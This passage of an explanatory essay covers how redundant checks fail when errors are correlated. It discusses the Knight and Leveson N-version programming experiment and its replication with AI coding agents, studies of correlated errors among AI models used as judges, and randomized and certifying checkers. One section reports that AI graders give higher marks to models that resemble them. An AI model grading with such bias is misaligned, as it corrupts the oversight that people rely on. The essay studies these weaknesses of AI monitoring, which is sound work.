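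Programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes affected the same inputs. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so programmers working separately were more likely to make mistakes on them.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the initial tests. The failure counts below are per million tests:

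| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were unrelated | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. A vote of three student programs failed 40 times per million tests. Judging by the students' failure rates, it would have failed about once if their errors had been unrelated. In the 2026 experiment, one program caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so most of the improvement to 131 came from outvoting that program.

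The AI agents' most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

### The dispute over the 1986 experiment

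The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming. As quoted in Knight and Leveson's reply, he and his former students objected that the program was small, the testing inadequate and the programming "casual". They thought stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before the final tests.

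Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement. UCLA had counted identical faults but not tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also fixed much of the design, which left less room for the versions to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since used methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

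The reply makes a convincing case that programmers cannot be assumed to make unrelated errors just because they work separately. It does not establish how often versions of a large system written by professional teams would fail together. Knight and Leveson had said in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not make N-version programming useless.

American aviation rules effectively limit each of the most critical systems to one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

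### When one AI model checks another

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 percent on the other. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33 and 13 percent of the time, respectively.

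Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so these figures do not prove that the models work alike. But shared errors mislead anyone who relies on the models' agreement, whatever the cause. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models used as graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

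Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ are both wrong:

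p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 8 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were unrelated. The second judge would therefore repeat about 60 percent of the first one's mistakes. It would still catch the other 40 percent, which may well make it worth using, but agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than it seems.

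Larger panels add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such models to the panel could never raise the number of effectively independent judgments above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time. The correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

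A majority can also outvote a model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, though not necessarily with the same answer. On each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right option, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of the questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of models look safer than it is.

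Choosing models from different companies does not reliably make a second check independent. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, doing so lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, that share rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small, freely downloadable ones, but the small models made many more mistakes. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the votes more independent, but the majority vote of the larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

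Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected models by how differently they write, measured by how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

Asking the same model again can be a weaker check than asking a different one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a model can repeat a mistake consistently, though GPT-4.1 is an old model and the figure may not apply to current ones.

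Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the error.

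*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing an AI checker on mistakes made by the model it will check. A checker that is excellent at finding randomly planted errors may still miss the errors the model tends to make.

### Testing a product with random numbers

A check can avoid many shared errors by using a different and easier calculation, as multiplying back did for the Pentium's divisions. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described such a test for matrix multiplication. To get each entry in the product of matrices A and B, a program multiplies the numbers in a row of A by those in a column of B and adds the results. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50.

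Freivalds's test multiplies B by a random column of 0s and 1s, called r, and then multiplies A by the result. It compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match, because A(Br) = (AB)r. There are four possible choices of r here:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | No |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Yes |

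One trial finds this error half the time. For matrices of any size, a trial misses a wrong product at most half the time. If every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry in C, switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. Twenty trials, each with new random numbers, therefore miss an error with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million.

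In computer science, the soundness error is the greatest chance of accepting a false claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines it as a limit that must hold even if somebody chose the false claim to deceive the checker. Freivalds's test meets this standard as long as nobody can predict the random vector r before producing the claimed matrix product C.

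The test saves no work on a matrix this small. But multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 trials take at most 6 billion, or 0.6 percent as many. With rounded numbers the test has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors. It also confirms only that C is the product of A and B, so a correctly calculated product will pass every time even if A contains wrong data.

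### Program checkers and answers with evidence

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced a general kind of test called a program checker. It tests the answer a program gives to one problem, and may run the program on other problems to do so. The checker must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on every problem, and almost always report a fault if the answer is wrong. Not counting those extra runs, the checker must take less time than solving the problem, so it can't just repeat the calculation.

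"Designing Programs That Check Their Work" gives the example of a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are identical apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program reports that they differ. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the points in the chosen network, and has the program compare the result with G. If the networks differ, a correct program will report a match only when the coin has chosen G. If they are identical, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the coin chose, so the program has only a 50 percent chance of giving the expected answer. After 20 rounds, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing.

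The checker works without prior knowledge of whether the networks are identical. But it verifies only one answer, and it may raise an alarm even when that answer is right, because the program failed on a shuffled network. Someone also has to invent a suitable checker for each kind of problem and write it without mistakes.

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning evidence with its answer. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and add this equation:

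21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

The user can confirm that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The user does not need to know how the program found the answer. Lean's kernel relies on the same principle, with a formal proof as the evidence.

The evidence has to support the whole answer. If a route planner gives a 300-kilometre route as the shortest, a driver can check its length on a map, but this does not prove that no shorter route exists. For many results, such as a forecast of economic damage, nobody knows how to produce evidence that would settle whether they are right.

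### Cheap estimates alongside a simulation

Many simulations solve differential equations in small steps, each starting from the previous result, so one error can corrupt all the later steps. *Silent error detection in numerical time-stepping schemes* (Benson, Schmit and Schreiber, 2013) proposes also calculating each step by a second method that needs less computation. The two results normally differ a little, so the program checks for a sudden change in the difference.

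If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size, the midpoint method with steps of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.105 at each step. Euler's method, which is less accurate, multiplies it by 1.1 and needs almost no extra computation because it reuses part of the midpoint calculation. If both methods start each step from the midpoint method's last result, their results differ by 0.0050, 0.0055 and 0.0061 over the first three steps. If a hardware fault adds 0.01 to the midpoint result at the third step, the difference there rises to 0.0161.

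When researchers inserted artificial errors into simulations, comparing the results of two different methods caught nearly all the errors that mattered without slowing the work much. However, a real sudden change in the solution can cause a false alarm. The comparison also cannot easily detect an error in a value stored between steps, because the midpoint and Euler methods both start from the same wrong number. Running the main method twice would have the same weakness. If the equation is wrong, both methods will solve the wrong equation.

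### Wrong data and wrong questions

Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the false figures for Uzbekistan in the climate study or the five rows missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's average.

Two checkers may also misunderstand the question in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined 198 problems and found four on which all four AI models tested gave the same wrong answer. In one, they followed the usual convention of reporting a chemical reaction's energy per mole and answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram.

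Knight and Leveson gave all 27 students the same specification, so a mistake in it could have affected every program. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found that it was still ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and they traced some of the AI agents' failures to this ambiguity.
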